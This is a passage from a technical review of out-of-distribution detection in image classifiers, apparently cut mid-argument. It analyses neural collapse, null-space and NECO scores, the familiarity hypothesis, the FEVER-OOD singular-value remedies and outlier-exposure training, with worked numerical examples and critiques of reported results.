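P_null h → P_null μ_G

Every training input therefore ends up with the same null-space component, which need not be zero. For example, if the features of two classes have collapsed to (5, 1, 6) and (1, 5, 6), their mean is (3, 3, 6) and the centred features are (2, −2, 0) and (−2, 2, 0). The class vectors point in the same directions as the centred features, so the mean lies entirely in the null space. Every training input then has a null-space share of 0.93, even though the collapse is complete.

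An unfamiliar input with features (5, 1, 3) has a share of 0.88, so a NuSA detector would rate it as more familiar than the training data. Subtracting the mean first gives a null-space component of length 0 for the training inputs and 3 for the unfamiliar one. The shifted origin that Wang and colleagues used in 2022 wouldn't fix the wrong rating, because their shift lies in the row space.

Real networks only approach this state. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier point out that collapse often appears in training images but not in test images. They also note that the proof that collapse is optimal uses a simplified model, which treats each feature vector as a free variable and penalises size. Peng and colleagues still found within-class scatter in the null space of networks trained on CIFAR images with unequal class sizes, often with more scatter for rare classes.

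The training data also affect how widely the features spread. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, trained ResNet-50 networks on eight narrow image collections and measured the effective rank of the features, which is roughly the number of directions over which they spread. Out of a possible 2,048, the effective rank was 5.2 for six classes of colon tissue and 308 for five classes of rock photographs, which vary much more within each class.

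### What collapse leaves open

Neural collapse describes the features of training data, and a network can reach it in more than one way. The network may respond only to whatever separates the classes, so that most other differences between images don't affect the features. Unfamiliar inputs then also have almost no component in the null space. Alternatively, the network may be able to produce large null-space components but not do so for training inputs. Unfamiliar inputs would stand out from training inputs only in this second case.

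Yang and colleagues give a small linear model in which a network responds only to class differences. Each input is x = ya + s, where the label y is 1 or −1, a is a fixed direction, and s is variation unrelated to the label. The features are Ax, and training penalises the size of A. Any response to s increases the penalty without reducing the loss, so the best A responds only to a. An unfamiliar input that differs from the training data only in directions perpendicular to a therefore has almost the same features as a familiar one. They argue that something like this happens in networks trained on a single kind of image.

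*Pursuing Feature Separation based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) also starts from the dimensions that neural collapse leaves unused, but it uses known outliers and an extra loss term to move OOD features into them.

### NECO and the orthogonality claim

Ben Ammar and colleagues propose that unfamiliar features move into the spare dimensions without such help. They add a fifth property to the four of neural collapse: as training continues, the mean feature vector of an OOD dataset becomes perpendicular to the mean of every ID class. They measure the deviation from this as

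average over classes c of |cos(μ_c, μ_OOD)|

The main test used CIFAR-10 as training data, with CIFAR-100 and the SVHN house numbers as OOD data. Ben Ammar and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 350 epochs and a Vision Transformer for 6,000 steps, and computed the deviation at regular intervals. The deviation fell towards low values in both models, and fell much lower in the transformer.

There are two reasons to be careful with this result. First, low cosines are normal in a space with many dimensions. Two random directions in the transformer's 768 dimensions have a typical absolute cosine of about 0.03. Second, when Ben Ammar and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained transformer on ImageNet, the deviation was at most about 0.2 at the start and fell only slightly. They suggest that pretraining had already caused most of the reduction.

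The third reason is that the mean of several OOD feature vectors can lie in the null space even when the individual vectors don't. In the three-feature classifier, the OOD vectors (3, 0, 4) and (−3, 0, 4) each have a row-space component of length 3, but their mean, (0, 0, 4), lies entirely in the null space. Ben Ammar and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem covers only the OOD mean. In a ResNet-18, components can't cancel this way because features are never negative. Exact orthogonality there would mean that no OOD image activates any feature that the ID classes use, which is far stronger than anything Ben Ammar and colleagues measured.

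One step in the theorem's proof also relies on a false lemma, that perpendicular vectors stay perpendicular after projection onto a smaller subspace. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but both project to (1, 0) on the first axis. The theorem doesn't need the lemma, because if the chosen subspace lies within the span of the ID class means, a vector perpendicular to all those means has no component in that subspace.

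The NECO score measures how much of a feature vector lies in the directions in which training features vary most:

NECO(h) = ‖Ph‖ / ‖h‖

Here P projects onto the first principal components of the training features, and a high ratio suggests a familiar input. The ratio resembles the NuSA score, but its subspace comes from the data instead of from W. If collapse were complete and the features centred, the two subspaces would be the same. For transformers, Ben Ammar and colleagues multiply the ratio by the maximum logit. The table gives the average AUROC over five OOD sets for networks trained on ImageNet.

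| Network | Maximum logit | Ratio alone | Ratio × maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 92.99% | 91.51% | 94.05% |
| SwinV2 (transformer) | 76.75% | 78.31% | 80.56% |
| DeiT (transformer) | 75.86% | 60.10% | 77.44% |
| ResNet-50 | 69.54% | 71.85% | 78.89% |

The product beat both of its factors on all four networks, so the ratio contains information that the maximum logit lacks. On ViT-B/16, the product also beat the twelve other methods in the comparison. On DeiT and ResNet-50, some of those methods did better, including one based on distances to the class means.

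The choice of subspace makes these results less convincing as evidence for neural collapse. For each OOD set, Ben Ammar and colleagues chose the number of principal components that gave the lowest FPR95 on that set. This favours NECO, although they report that performance changes little above a certain number of components. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the best choices were 130 components against CIFAR-100 and 250 against SVHN, whereas ten fully collapsed classes would vary in only nine directions.

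The NECO paper reports that NuSA did nearly as well as NECO on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with an average AUROC of 90.7% against 91.3%. This would be good evidence that OOD inputs have larger null-space shares if the paper's version of NuSA used the null space of W, but it may not have. The paper also reports 90.9% for NuSA on ViT-B/16, whose last layer normally has no null space, so NuSA should do no better than chance there. The paper's version must use some other subspace on ViT-B/16, and may do so on ResNet-18 too.

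### Distance from the class weights

Liu and Qin directly tested the alignment between features and class weights. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and computed the cosine between each centred feature vector and the weight vector of its predicted class. The average cosine was higher for CIFAR-10 images than for SVHN images throughout training, including well before any complete collapse. After 50 epochs, their detector had an AUROC of 94.4%, compared with 91.3% for the maximum softmax probability.

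Their score adds two parts:

score = ‖w_c‖ cos(w_c, h − μ_G) + α‖h‖₁

The second part is the sum of the absolute feature values, with a weight α chosen using random noise images. Liu and Qin included it because the clusters are less distinct in networks such as an ImageNet ResNet-50, and because OOD features tend to lie closer to the origin. They attribute the shorter OOD features to training, which pushes ID features outwards to make room for equally spaced class means but puts no such pressure on OOD features.

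A low cosine can mean either that a feature vector has moved into the null space or that it lies between two classes. If three class vectors are spaced 120° apart in a plane, a centred feature vector halfway between two of them has a cosine of only 0.5 with each and no null-space component.

### Whether the ignored directions stay random

Zöngür and colleagues, who developed the ActSub detector, offer another explanation, mentioned in the first section. They argue that the ignored directions keep the behaviour of the network's random initial weights. Random networks can produce useful features, so these directions might distinguish unfamiliar inputs even without neural collapse.

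One objection, also raised there, is that the same weights usually affect many feature directions. Suppose one weight θ produces two features, θx and 2θx, and the last layer uses only the first. For x = 2, raising θ from 1 to 1.5 changes the feature vector from (2, 4) to (3, 6). The ignored feature changes twice as much as the one the loss depends on.

The null space also changes during training. With a learning rate of 0.1, one training step on (4, 1, 6) adds about 0.0047 × (4, 1, 6) to the first class vector, changing its third entry from 0 to 0.028. The third axis is then no longer in the null space. A direction that has no effect on the layer's output at the end of training may have affected it for much of the training.

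Weight decay is the most serious problem for the random-features explanation. Ben Ammar and colleagues trained their CIFAR ResNet-18 for 200 epochs with a batch size of 128, a weight decay of 0.0005, momentum of 0.9 and a learning rate that fell from 0.1 along a cosine curve. Over those roughly 78,000 steps, at an average learning rate of 0.05, a weight with no gradient would shrink to 14% of its initial value without momentum. With the usual form of momentum, which makes the decay about ten times as strong, it would shrink to a few billionths.

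This calculation is exact only for a linear feature layer with a fixed null space. In a ResNet, nonlinear functions and normalization steps come between the weights and the features. Most weights also have a gradient, so the original argument that they stay random does not apply to them.

Yang and colleagues provide some evidence from real networks. They fine-tuned DINOv2, a transformer pretrained on varied images, on one narrow collection, and the effective rank of its features fell during training. The directions unrelated to the classes did not keep their initial behaviour. This isn't a direct test, because they measured high-variance directions and not the null space of W.

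A weaker version of the explanation is more plausible. Some fine-tuning runs are very short. For example, Ben Ammar and colleagues trained their transformer on CIFAR-10 for only 500 steps when they compared detectors. Ignored directions could survive such a short run largely intact, but they would then contain pretrained features, not random ones. The good results of Zöngür and colleagues on far-OOD images show that the ignored directions are useful, but these results are equally consistent with pretrained, random or newly learned features.

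### Two ways for the null-space share to rise

The null-space share is a ratio, so it can rise because the null-space component grows or because the row-space component shrinks. For example, suppose a typical ID input to the three-feature classifier has the feature vector (4, 0, 3), with a row-space component of length 4 and a null-space component of length 3.

| Input | Feature vector | Null-space share | Top probability | Energy |
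|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical ID input | (4, 0, 3) | 0.60 | 0.982 | 4.02 |
| Null-space component grows | (4, 0, 5.33) | 0.80 | 0.982 | 4.02 |
| Row-space component shrinks | (2.25, 0, 3) | 0.80 | 0.905 | 2.35 |
| Both components shrink by half | (2, 0, 1.5) | 0.60 | 0.881 | 2.13 |

NuSA gives the two middle unfamiliar inputs, with shares of 0.80, the same score. If the null-space component has grown, the logits are unchanged and only a feature-based detector can detect the change. If the row-space component has shrunk, the energy falls by 1.67 and a logit-based detector would work just as well. When both components shrink by half, energy detects the change but NuSA does not.

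A high AUROC for NuSA or a similar ratio therefore doesn't show that unfamiliar inputs have larger feature components in the null space. Showing that requires measuring the two lengths in the ratio separately.

### The familiarity hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer argue that feature activations mostly shrink on unfamiliar images. Their familiarity hypothesis is that detectors based on the maximum logit succeed because these images lack features the network has learned, not because they contain new ones. A picture of an unknown animal activates fewer of the features for fur, wheels or wings that would raise some class's logit, so all the logits stay low.

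In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, images from those classes activated about ten features above a value of 1, while images from the other four classes activated about six. The known classes activated more features at every threshold except the very lowest.

Their main experiment used photographs from PASCAL VOC, a dataset that marks the outline of each object. They trained a classifier on eight classes and held out seven as novel classes. They blurred the object in a photograph and left the background sharp to see which features responded to the object. They then calculated how much each feature lowered the highest logit of a novel image, compared with that feature's average contribution in images of the predicted class.

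In the most novel-looking image, 6.23 of the drop in the logit came from features that normally respond to the object and raise the logit. Another 1.11 came from features that normally stay low when the object is present and lower the logit when active. All other object-related features together accounted for 0.18. Across all 857 novel images, missing object features explained nearly all the variation in the novelty score.

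Dietterich and Guyer also tested three predictions. The first was that if detection depends on familiarity, hiding a known object should make it look novel. Blurring the known objects cut the AUROC from 67% to 54%, as predicted. The second was that training on 80 additional CIFAR-100 classes should produce better features for the known classes, and this training raised the AUROC from 75.7% to 88.6%. The third was that the maximum logit should outperform the Mahalanobis distance, which uses all the features and measures how far they are from the class means. On CIFAR-10, the maximum logit had an AUROC of 88%, compared with 60% for the Mahalanobis distance.

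The PASCAL experiment can't rule out novelty in the null space, because it breaks down a logit, and a null-space component's contributions to any logit always sum to zero. It explains only how logit-based detectors work. The comparison with the Mahalanobis distance does bear on what the features contain, but every test in it used novel classes from the same dataset as the known ones. With images from entirely different domains, Yang and colleagues found the opposite order, with an average AUROC of 91.2% for Mahalanobis and 81.7% for energy. On new classes from the same domain, the two were almost equal, at 72.4% and 72.9%.

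Later studies mostly accept the hypothesis as a description of existing detectors. *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) reports that noisy images are easier to detect than clear images of unfamiliar characters, and presents this as evidence for the hypothesis. The evidence is weak because noisy images may also contain more new features. In *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*, Lang (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for novel classes that resemble known ones so closely that the network accepts them with high confidence.

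*Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) tries to solve the problem that the hypothesis describes. A detector that checks only for familiar features will miss an anomaly that has all of them plus something new. Dietterich and Guyer give the example of a photograph that shows a known object next to an unknown one. The 2023 paper's method looks for parts of the input that the familiar features don't explain, and the paper reports fewer missed anomalies. If the network has encoded the new object at all, the null space is one place where evidence of it could remain.

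### What the feature lengths show

Most reports of OOD feature lengths concern the whole vector. Like Liu and Qin, *DAVIS* (2026) reports that the features of well-trained networks have larger values for ID inputs than for OOD inputs. This isn't universal, and a detector doesn't always flag short features as OOD. In tests with a SwinV2 transformer, *Mahalanobis++* (2025) found that halving the length of OOD features made a Mahalanobis detector accept all of them as familiar.

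Yang and colleagues measured the part of each image's feature vector that lies outside the main class-related directions. This part was longer on average for OOD images than for ID images in 38 of 40 comparisons, even on the collections where training had compressed the features most. This supports the idea that OOD features grow outside the class directions, although those directions were computed from the training data and their span may differ from the row space of W.

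If both findings hold in the same network, an unfamiliar input's feature vector is shorter overall than a familiar input's but has a longer component outside the class directions. By Pythagoras' theorem, its component inside them must then be shorter. Logit-based detectors would catch this decrease but miss the increase outside the class directions.

Yang and colleagues also changed the features by training the ResNet-50 networks to predict both the class and the information in DINOv2's features that doesn't separate the classes. Effective rank rose on most of the collections. On images from other domains, the average AUROC increased from 91.2% to 95.6% for the Mahalanobis distance and from 81.7% to 85.4% for energy. Energy can improve only if the logits change, so the extra training must have affected the row-space components too.

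## Blind spots of the energy score and attempts to shrink them

NuSA and the principal-subspace residual measure parts of the features that the energy score largely or wholly misses. FEVER-OOD, by Isaac-Medina and colleagues (preprint 2024, International Conference on Computer Vision 2025), instead keeps the energy score and retrains networks so that less feature information is lost in the last layer. Its best settings lowered the average FPR95 on every benchmark tested. But its main remedy, an extra linear layer, can't reduce the number of feature directions that have no effect on the classifier's output, so its gains need another explanation.

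### Directions that barely change the logits

Isaac-Medina and colleagues assume that OOD inputs lie, on average, at least a distance d_b from ID inputs in feature space. Let δ be the difference between the feature vectors of an OOD input and an ID input. If δ lies in the null space of W, the two inputs have the same logits and therefore the same energy, as the first section showed. FEVER-OOD calls this the null space vulnerability.

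The second vulnerability concerns displacements that do change the logits, but only slightly. The singular value decomposition of W shows how slight the change can be. If W has rank k, the decomposition provides k perpendicular unit vectors v₁, …, v_k that span the row space, and k perpendicular unit vectors u₁, …, u_k in the space of logits, with

Wvᵢ = σᵢuᵢ

The positive numbers σᵢ are the non-zero singular values of W. Moving the features one unit along vᵢ moves the logits a distance of σᵢ. Any displacement in the row space has the form δ = a₁v₁ + … + a_kv_k, so by Pythagoras' theorem

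‖Wδ‖² = σ₁²a₁² + … + σ_k²a_k² ≥ σ_min²(a₁² + … + a_k²) = σ_min²‖δ‖²

A displacement δ of length at least d_b therefore changes the logits by at least d_b σ_min, where σ_min is the smallest of the σᵢ. The change equals d_b σ_min when δ has length d_b and points along the direction whose singular value is σ_min.

The displacement must be perpendicular to the null space, not just outside it. Otherwise the change can be arbitrarily close to zero, as Isaac-Medina and colleagues show in their supplement. In the three-feature classifier, δ = (0.01, 0, 6) lies outside the null space and is more than 6 units long, but it changes the logits by only 0.01.

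Shortening that classifier's second weight vector from (0, 1, 0) to (0, 0.1, 0) illustrates the second vulnerability. The singular values are now 1 and 0.1. Moving (4, 1, 0.5) by 6 units along the first axis raises the energy from 4.02 to 10.00. Moving it the same distance along the second axis raises the energy only to 4.04, although neither movement is in the null space.

### From logits to energy

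The bound applies to the logits, and Isaac-Medina and colleagues use it as a stand-in for the smallest change in energy, which is harder to calculate. The gradient of the energy with respect to the logits is the vector of class probabilities, whose length is at most 1. As Yang and colleagues point out, the energy therefore can't change by more than the logits do. However, a large change in the logits doesn't guarantee a large change in energy.

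In the original three-feature classifier, both singular values are 1. The feature vector (4, 1, 0.5) has an energy of 4.05, and so does (3.36, 3.36, 0.5), which lies halfway between the two classes. The two vectors are 2.4 units apart, and their difference lies entirely in the row space. FEVER-OOD's claim that a larger σ_min guarantees "detectable energy variations" is therefore too strong.

Some loss of this kind is unavoidable because the energy is a single number. Around any d-dimensional feature vector, small movements in d − 1 of d mutually perpendicular directions barely change the energy. A classifier with 100 features, 100 classes and no null space still has 99 such directions. The null space is worse in that the energy stays the same however far the features move along it.

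### Three remedies

The first remedy, null-space reduction, inserts a linear layer G between the features and the last layer. It shortens the d features to r numbers:

logits = WGh + b

W now has r columns instead of d, so its own null space is smaller. The other two remedies add a penalty to the training loss L:

L + λ / σ_min(W)

L + λ σ_max(W) / σ_min(W)

The first penalty pushes the smallest singular value up. The second pushes the condition number down, which is the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest. This second penalty is meant to make the logits respond about equally to movement in every direction of the row space.

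There is reason to expect a small σ_min in an ordinary classifier. When the class vectors are linearly independent, σ_min can't exceed the length of their sum divided by √C. As the previous section explained, cross-entropy training doesn't change that sum, while weight decay shrinks it. The weakest direction may then be close to the one that raises all logits together, and moving along that direction changes the energy but not the class probabilities. Keeping its singular value from becoming too small could therefore help the energy score in particular, although the FEVER-OOD experiments didn't check which direction had the smallest singular value.

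Neither penalty guarantees a better separation of energies. Multiplying W by 10 and dividing all features by 10 makes σ_min ten times larger and d_b ten times smaller but leaves every logit unchanged. The condition number can also fall without any increase in σ_min. Singular values of 10 and 1 give a condition number of 10, while 1 and 1 give the ideal value of 1, but σ_min is 1 in both cases. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the second penalty did lower the largest singular value, and with CIFAR-100 it kept all of them low.

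### The rank limit on the extra layer

Two linear layers in a row act as a single linear map. The combined matrix WG has C rows, so its rank is at most C. Its null space therefore has at least d − C dimensions in the original feature space, the same minimum as without the extra layer.

For a network with 512 features and ten classes, a 64-dimensional extra layer, G, cuts the last layer's null space from 502 dimensions to 54. But G maps 512 numbers to 64, so its own null space has at least 448 dimensions, and the two layers together discard at least 448 + 54 = 502. Isaac-Medina and colleagues tested an ImageNet-100 network with 512 features and 100 classes. There, a 100-dimensional extra layer completely removes the last layer's 412-dimensional null space, but the extra layer has a null space of at least 412 dimensions, so the information is lost one layer earlier.

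The extra layer doesn't let the classifier compute anything new from given features either. If r is at least C, the classifier can produce exactly the same sets of logits with or without the layer, because G can hold any C × d matrix in its first C rows and W can copy the results to the output. Any gain must come from training, which may reach different weights or change the features.

The penalties have a similar gap when a network combines them with the extra layer, because they apply to W alone. If both singular values of W are 1 but those of G are 1 and 0.01, the combined map shrinks inputs along one direction almost to zero, which the penalties do not measure.

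### Three sources of artificial outliers

Isaac-Medina and colleagues added their remedies to three existing methods that train the energy score on artificial outliers. All three feed the energy into a small neural network, which learns to tell training inputs from these outliers. The methods differ in how they make the outliers:

- VOS (virtual outlier synthesis) makes them as feature vectors. Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, fit a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class, with a shared covariance, and sample unlikely points from it.
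- FFS also works with feature vectors, but samples them from a normalizing flow, a network that learns a more flexible distribution. The method comes from *Normalizing Flow based Feature Synthesis for Outlier-Aware Object Detection* (2023).
- Dream-OOD makes outliers as pictures. Du, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dream the Impossible*, use the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce 1,000 images per class that resemble the class without quite belonging to it.

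With VOS and FFS, the extra layer changes the outliers as well as the classifier. Suppose a class varies equally in all 128 features of a CIFAR-10 network. On average, 118/128, or 92%, of a sampled outlier's squared displacement from the class mean then lies in the null space, where it doesn't affect the energy. The share is 84% with 64 features and zero with ten. Training on shorter feature vectors would therefore let more of each outlier's displacement affect the energy score. Real features don't vary equally in all directions, so these percentages are only a guide.

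Dream-OOD is a cleaner test, since its outlier images stay the same whatever the last layers look like.

### Results with VOS and FFS

For CIFAR-10, Isaac-Medina and colleagues trained a WideResNet with 128 features, repeated each setting five times, and averaged over five OOD datasets. The VOS results for the extra layer without penalties are a direct test of whether a smaller null space in the last layer helps:

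| Width of extra layer | Null space of last layer | Directions ignored by W and G together | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra layer | at least 118 | at least 118 | 33.7% | 92.2% |
| 96 | at least 86 | at least 118 | 31.2% | 93.9% |
| 64 | at least 54 | at least 118 | 30.1% | 93.9% |
| 32 | at least 22 | at least 118 | 32.6% | 93.7% |
| 10 | normally 0 | at least 118 | 37.6% | 92.7% |

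The narrowest layer had the highest FPR95, and its classification accuracy fell from 94.8% to 92.0%. It should have done best if the size of the last layer's null space were the main problem. Isaac-Medina and colleagues suggest that ten features are too few to model the training data and make useful outliers from it.

On CIFAR-10, the best VOS setting combined a 96-dimensional layer with the penalty on 1/σ_min and had an FPR95 of 28.2%. This penalty helped mainly in combination with the layer, since without the layer it gave 33.2%, barely better than the original 33.7%. The condition-number penalty without the layer gave 32.5%.

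These differences are not large compared with the variation between runs; the best setting had a standard deviation of 4.2 points. Results from a single run can be misleading. The preprint, which gave one figure for each setting, reported that FPR95 fell from 34.0% to 24.9% for FFS with the 96-dimensional layer and the first penalty. In the five-run averages, the same change lowered FPR95 from 34.8% to 31.0%, less than half as much.

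On CIFAR-100, the original last layer has a null space of at least 28 dimensions, compared with 118 on CIFAR-10. (The preprint by Isaac-Medina and colleagues gives 18 for CIFAR-100, but 128 − 100 is 28.) The preprint suggests that the extra layer helped less on CIFAR-100 because the null space is smaller. In the final results, the best VOS setting lowered FPR95 from 71.0% to 68.6%, and the best FFS setting lowered it from 71.9% to 66.1%, so about two-thirds of OOD images would still pass as familiar.

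Object detection gives weaker evidence. With a detector trained on PASCAL VOC, a 768-dimensional layer and the condition-number penalty reduced the FPR95 of VOS on MS-COCO objects from 50.3% to 47.5%. The paper gives no error bars for this test. Du and colleagues' original VOS paper had already reported 47.5% without either change, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points. On OpenImages objects, the same changes lowered FPR95 from 53.1% to 49.4%.

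### Separating the remedies with Dream-OOD

Dream-OOD used a ResNet-34 with 512 features. The table shows the average FPR95 for each remedy alone and in combination, with a 100-dimensional extra layer:

| Change | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.96% | 39.33% |
| Penalty on 1/σ_min | 44.33% | 65.25% |
| Penalty on condition number | 48.50% | 64.79% |
| Extra layer | 42.77% | 37.28% |
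| Extra layer and penalty on 1/σ_min | 66.15% | 36.50% |
| Extra layer and penalty on condition number | did not learn the classes | 37.94% |

On ImageNet-100, a selection of 100 ImageNet classes, the best setting lowered FPR95 by 2.8 points and raised AUROC from 91.84% to 92.74%, while classification accuracy stayed close to 87.5%. The preprint had reported a larger drop in FPR95, from 39.98% to 35.93%, a relative reduction of 10.13%. The final paper's conclusion still includes that percentage, but the relative reduction calculated from the paper's averages is 7.2%.

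The extra layer accounts for 2.05 of the 2.83 points. The remaining 0.78 points, from 37.28% to 36.50%, are less than the standard deviation of either setting, so they are weak evidence for adding the penalty.

The improvement also came mostly from the textures dataset, where FPR95 fell from 50.7% to 42.3%, about three-quarters of the total gain. On the scene photographs of Places365 and SUN, the best setting lowered FPR95 by less than one point, and the extra layer alone made results on both slightly worse. Bitterwolf and colleagues' inspection also showed that texture photographs can be a poor test of whether a detector recognises new classes.

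Without the extra layer, both penalties made detection on ImageNet-100 much worse, although they left accuracy unchanged. Isaac-Medina and colleagues started from a network already trained on the 100 classes and trained it for only 20 more epochs. They suggest that the penalties disrupted features already fitted to the old last layer. With the extra layer, W had to start untrained because its shape had changed, so there was no existing fit to disrupt. Whatever the cause, a penalty designed to increase σ_min evidently does not improve the energy score by itself.

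The CIFAR-100 results show the opposite pattern. The penalty on 1/σ_min alone lowered FPR95 by 6.6 points, about four-fifths of the reduction from the extra layer, without shrinking the null space, which still had at least 412 dimensions.

But the CIFAR-100 baseline is unusually weak. In the original Dream-OOD paper, Du and colleagues reported an FPR95 of 40.3%. Isaac-Medina and colleagues obtained 51.0% when they reran the method, and their own best result, 42.8%, is also worse than the original figure. Part of the apparent gain may therefore be due to a poor rerun. The final version of Isaac-Medina and colleagues' paper describes its figures as averages over five runs, but its Dream-OOD averages for CIFAR-100 match the preprint's figures to the second decimal place, so they may still come from one run. The ImageNet-100 comparison is safer, since Du and colleagues reported 38.8%, close to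 the rerun's 39.3%.

### Why the penalties sometimes stop a network from learning

Several failures occurred when the extra layer had as many dimensions as there were classes. For VOS on CIFAR-10, a ten-dimensional layer with the penalty on 1/σ_min had a mean accuracy of 58% and a standard deviation of 39 points, which is consistent with three normal runs and two that ended at chance. Isaac-Medina and colleagues explain that without a null space in the last layer, the penalty affects every feature direction and can prevent the network from learning the classes.

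The size of the gradient suggests a more specific reason. A training step with learning rate η changes W by

(ηλ / σ_min²) u_min v_minᵀ

where u_min and v_min are the vectors that belong to the least singular value. The change grows very quickly as σ_min approaches zero, and random square matrices tend to have a least singular value close to zero. With a common way of choosing initial weights, σ_min is typically about 0.3 for a 100 × 512 matrix but about 0.006 for a 100 × 100 one. At the CIFAR learning rate of 0.1 and a λ of 0.001, the first step would then add a component of size 3 to a matrix whose largest singular value is only about 1.2. The ImageNet-100 runs used a learning rate a hundred times lower, which may be why the same combination worked there.

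### What could explain the gains

The Dream-OOD results offer some support for the extra layer. On both datasets, FPR95 fell steadily as the layer narrowed from 256 to 128 to 100 dimensions. W and G together mapped at least 412 directions to zero in every case, so this trend must come from a difference in training.

The extra layer may have helped by leading the earlier network to put more evidence of unfamiliarity into the row space, or by changing how weight decay acts on the classifier. With one layer, weight decay penalises the sum of the squared singular values of W. With two, the smallest penalty for a given product WG is proportional to the sum of the product's singular values, without squaring. This penalises small singular values relatively more, so it should favour a classifier that uses fewer directions, which is the opposite of FEVER-OOD's aim. On ImageNet-100, starting again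 with an untrained last layer may also have helped.

To illustrate the remedies, Isaac-Medina and colleagues moved away from the centre of one CIFAR-10 class in chosen directions. The energy stayed constant along the last layer's null space in both the original and modified VOS networks. Along the direction with the smallest singular value, it changed more in the modified network. This confirms that the penalty had its intended effect on W, but the displacements were artificial. The paper doesn't report how much of the difference between real ID and OOD images lies in the null space or along directions with small singular values, in either network.

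A useful control would add a square layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs. This would keep the last layer's null space at its original size but add the same kind of two-layer training and an untrained last layer. If it lowered FPR95 as much as the 100-dimensional layer did, null-space reduction could not be the reason. A second control would keep the feature extractor fixed and train only the last layers. Any gain that then disappeared would have to come from changes in the features.

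The supplement also includes detectors that use the features directly, and their results suggest that this could be an alternative to removing the null space. Wang and colleagues' combination of the residual and the logits, which doesn't require training on artificial outliers, had an FPR95 of 28.4% on CIFAR-10, almost the same as the best FEVER-OOD setting. On ImageNet-100 it was much worse overall, at 61.2%, but much better on textures, at 22.2%.

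## Training known outliers into the ignored directions

FEVER-OOD shrinks the last layer's null space so that the layer discards less evidence. *Pursuing Feature Separation based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, which Wu, Yu and colleagues presented in 2025, instead trains the classifier to put outliers into the null space. The training requires auxiliary outliers, images from outside the training classes that a developer can collect in advance. The method had fewer false acceptances than outlier exposure, an older way of using such images. But the paper's measurements suggest that outlier exposure already moves unfamiliar images into the null space, though it wasn't designed to.

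### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, fine-tuned classifiers on a mixture of ordinary training images and auxiliary outliers. For a training image, the loss is the usual cross-entropy. For an outlier, the loss rewards equal probabilities for all classes:

L_OE = −(1/C) Σᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of class i, and L_OE has a weight of 0.5 in the image experiments. At test time, Hendrycks and colleagues still scored inputs by their maximum softmax probability. The average AUROC of this score on outliers from other datasets rose from 89.3% to 97.8% for CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 87.9% for CIFAR-100.

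### From equal probabilities to the null space

Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, used the same loss for unknown inputs and proved that it is lowest when all C probabilities are equal. The logits must then be equal too:

Wh + b = t**1**, for some number t

If the class vectors are linearly independent, the feature vectors that satisfy this are

h = −W⁺b + tW⁺**1** + n, with Wn = 0

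The term −W⁺b is a fixed offset that compensates for the bias, W⁺**1** is the softmax-invariant direction, and n can be any vector in the null space. In a network with 128 features and ten classes, these solutions form a 119-dimensional set within the 128-dimensional feature space.

Steps on L_OE, like cross-entropy steps, don't change the sum of the class vectors, so weight decay still shrinks that sum towards zero. Once it reaches zero, no softmax-invariant direction remains, and the null space usually has one more dimension than before. At that point, an outlier with equal logits lies entirely in the null space, apart from the bias offset. The logits then also have a fixed sum, so the energy is the lowest possible when they are equal.

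This explains how a loss on the outputs can change where the features lie, and why the outliers become detectable. If training moves the outlier (4, 1, 6) in the three-feature classifier to (2.5, 2.5, 6), its top probability falls from 0.953 to 0.5 and its energy from 4.05 to 3.19. The third feature still has no effect on the detector's score. The detector catches the outlier because the other two features have changed, and it would do equally well if the third were 0.5.

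In a layer without biases, the zero vector also gives equal logits, as Dhamija and colleagues proved, so equal logits don't require a large null-space component. They noted that a subspace perpendicular to all class weights might do the same, but considered it less stable because a small perturbation could make the probabilities unequal. This is a fair concern for long feature vectors. Turning (0, 0, 6) by 10° towards the first axis gives a top probability of 0.74, whereas the same turn of (0, 0, 0.6) gives only 0.53. Dhamija and colleagues therefore added a term that shrinks outliers' feature vectors towards zero and keeps those of known classes above a minimum length. Wu and colleagues instead chose the perpendicular subspace.

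### The separation and clustering losses

For an auxiliary outlier, the separation loss is the mean absolute cosine between its feature vector and the class weight vectors:

L_Sep = (1/C) Σᵢ |cos(h, wᵢ)|

The separation loss is zero only if h is perpendicular to every class vector, which means h lies in the null space. Unlike L_OE, it does not depend on the length of h, so shrinking h doesn't reduce it.

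The two losses push the outlier (4, 1, 6) in different directions. L_OE falls fastest along (−0.45, 0.45, 0), which evens out the two features the classifier uses and leaves the third unchanged. L_Sep falls fastest along (−0.31, −0.45, 0.28), which lowers both of those features and raises the third. Outlier exposure directly changes only the row-space component, while the separation loss also lengthens the null-space component. In a real network, training changes weights shared by many images, so individual feature vectors won't follow these paths exactly.

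A clustering loss draws each in-distribution image towards the weight vector of its correct class y:

L_Clu = −cos(h, w_y)

This encourages the alignment between features and class weights that occurs in neural collapse. The full objective is

L_CE + αL_Clu on training images, plus λL_OE + βL_Sep on auxiliary outliers

with α = β = 1 and λ = 0.5. At test time, Wu and colleagues add the mean absolute cosine to the maximum softmax probability, and a high total suggests a familiar input:

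score = maxᵢ pᵢ + (1/C) Σᵢ |cos(h, wᵢ)|

The added term depends on the null-space component because a cosine divides by the length of the whole feature vector. The term is 0.60 for (4, 1, 0.5) but 0.34 for (4, 1, 6), so the score separates two vectors that have identical logits.

With many classes, however, the term becomes very small. If neural collapse is complete and a feature vector points along its class vector, the other C − 1 absolute cosines are each 1/(C − 1), and the mean is 2/C. That is 0.2 for ten classes and 0.02 for a hundred. A random direction in 128 dimensions has a mean absolute cosine of about 0.07, so with a hundred classes a random vector would score as more familiar than a perfectly collapsed one. The term can help only if training has brought the outliers' cosines even closer to zero.

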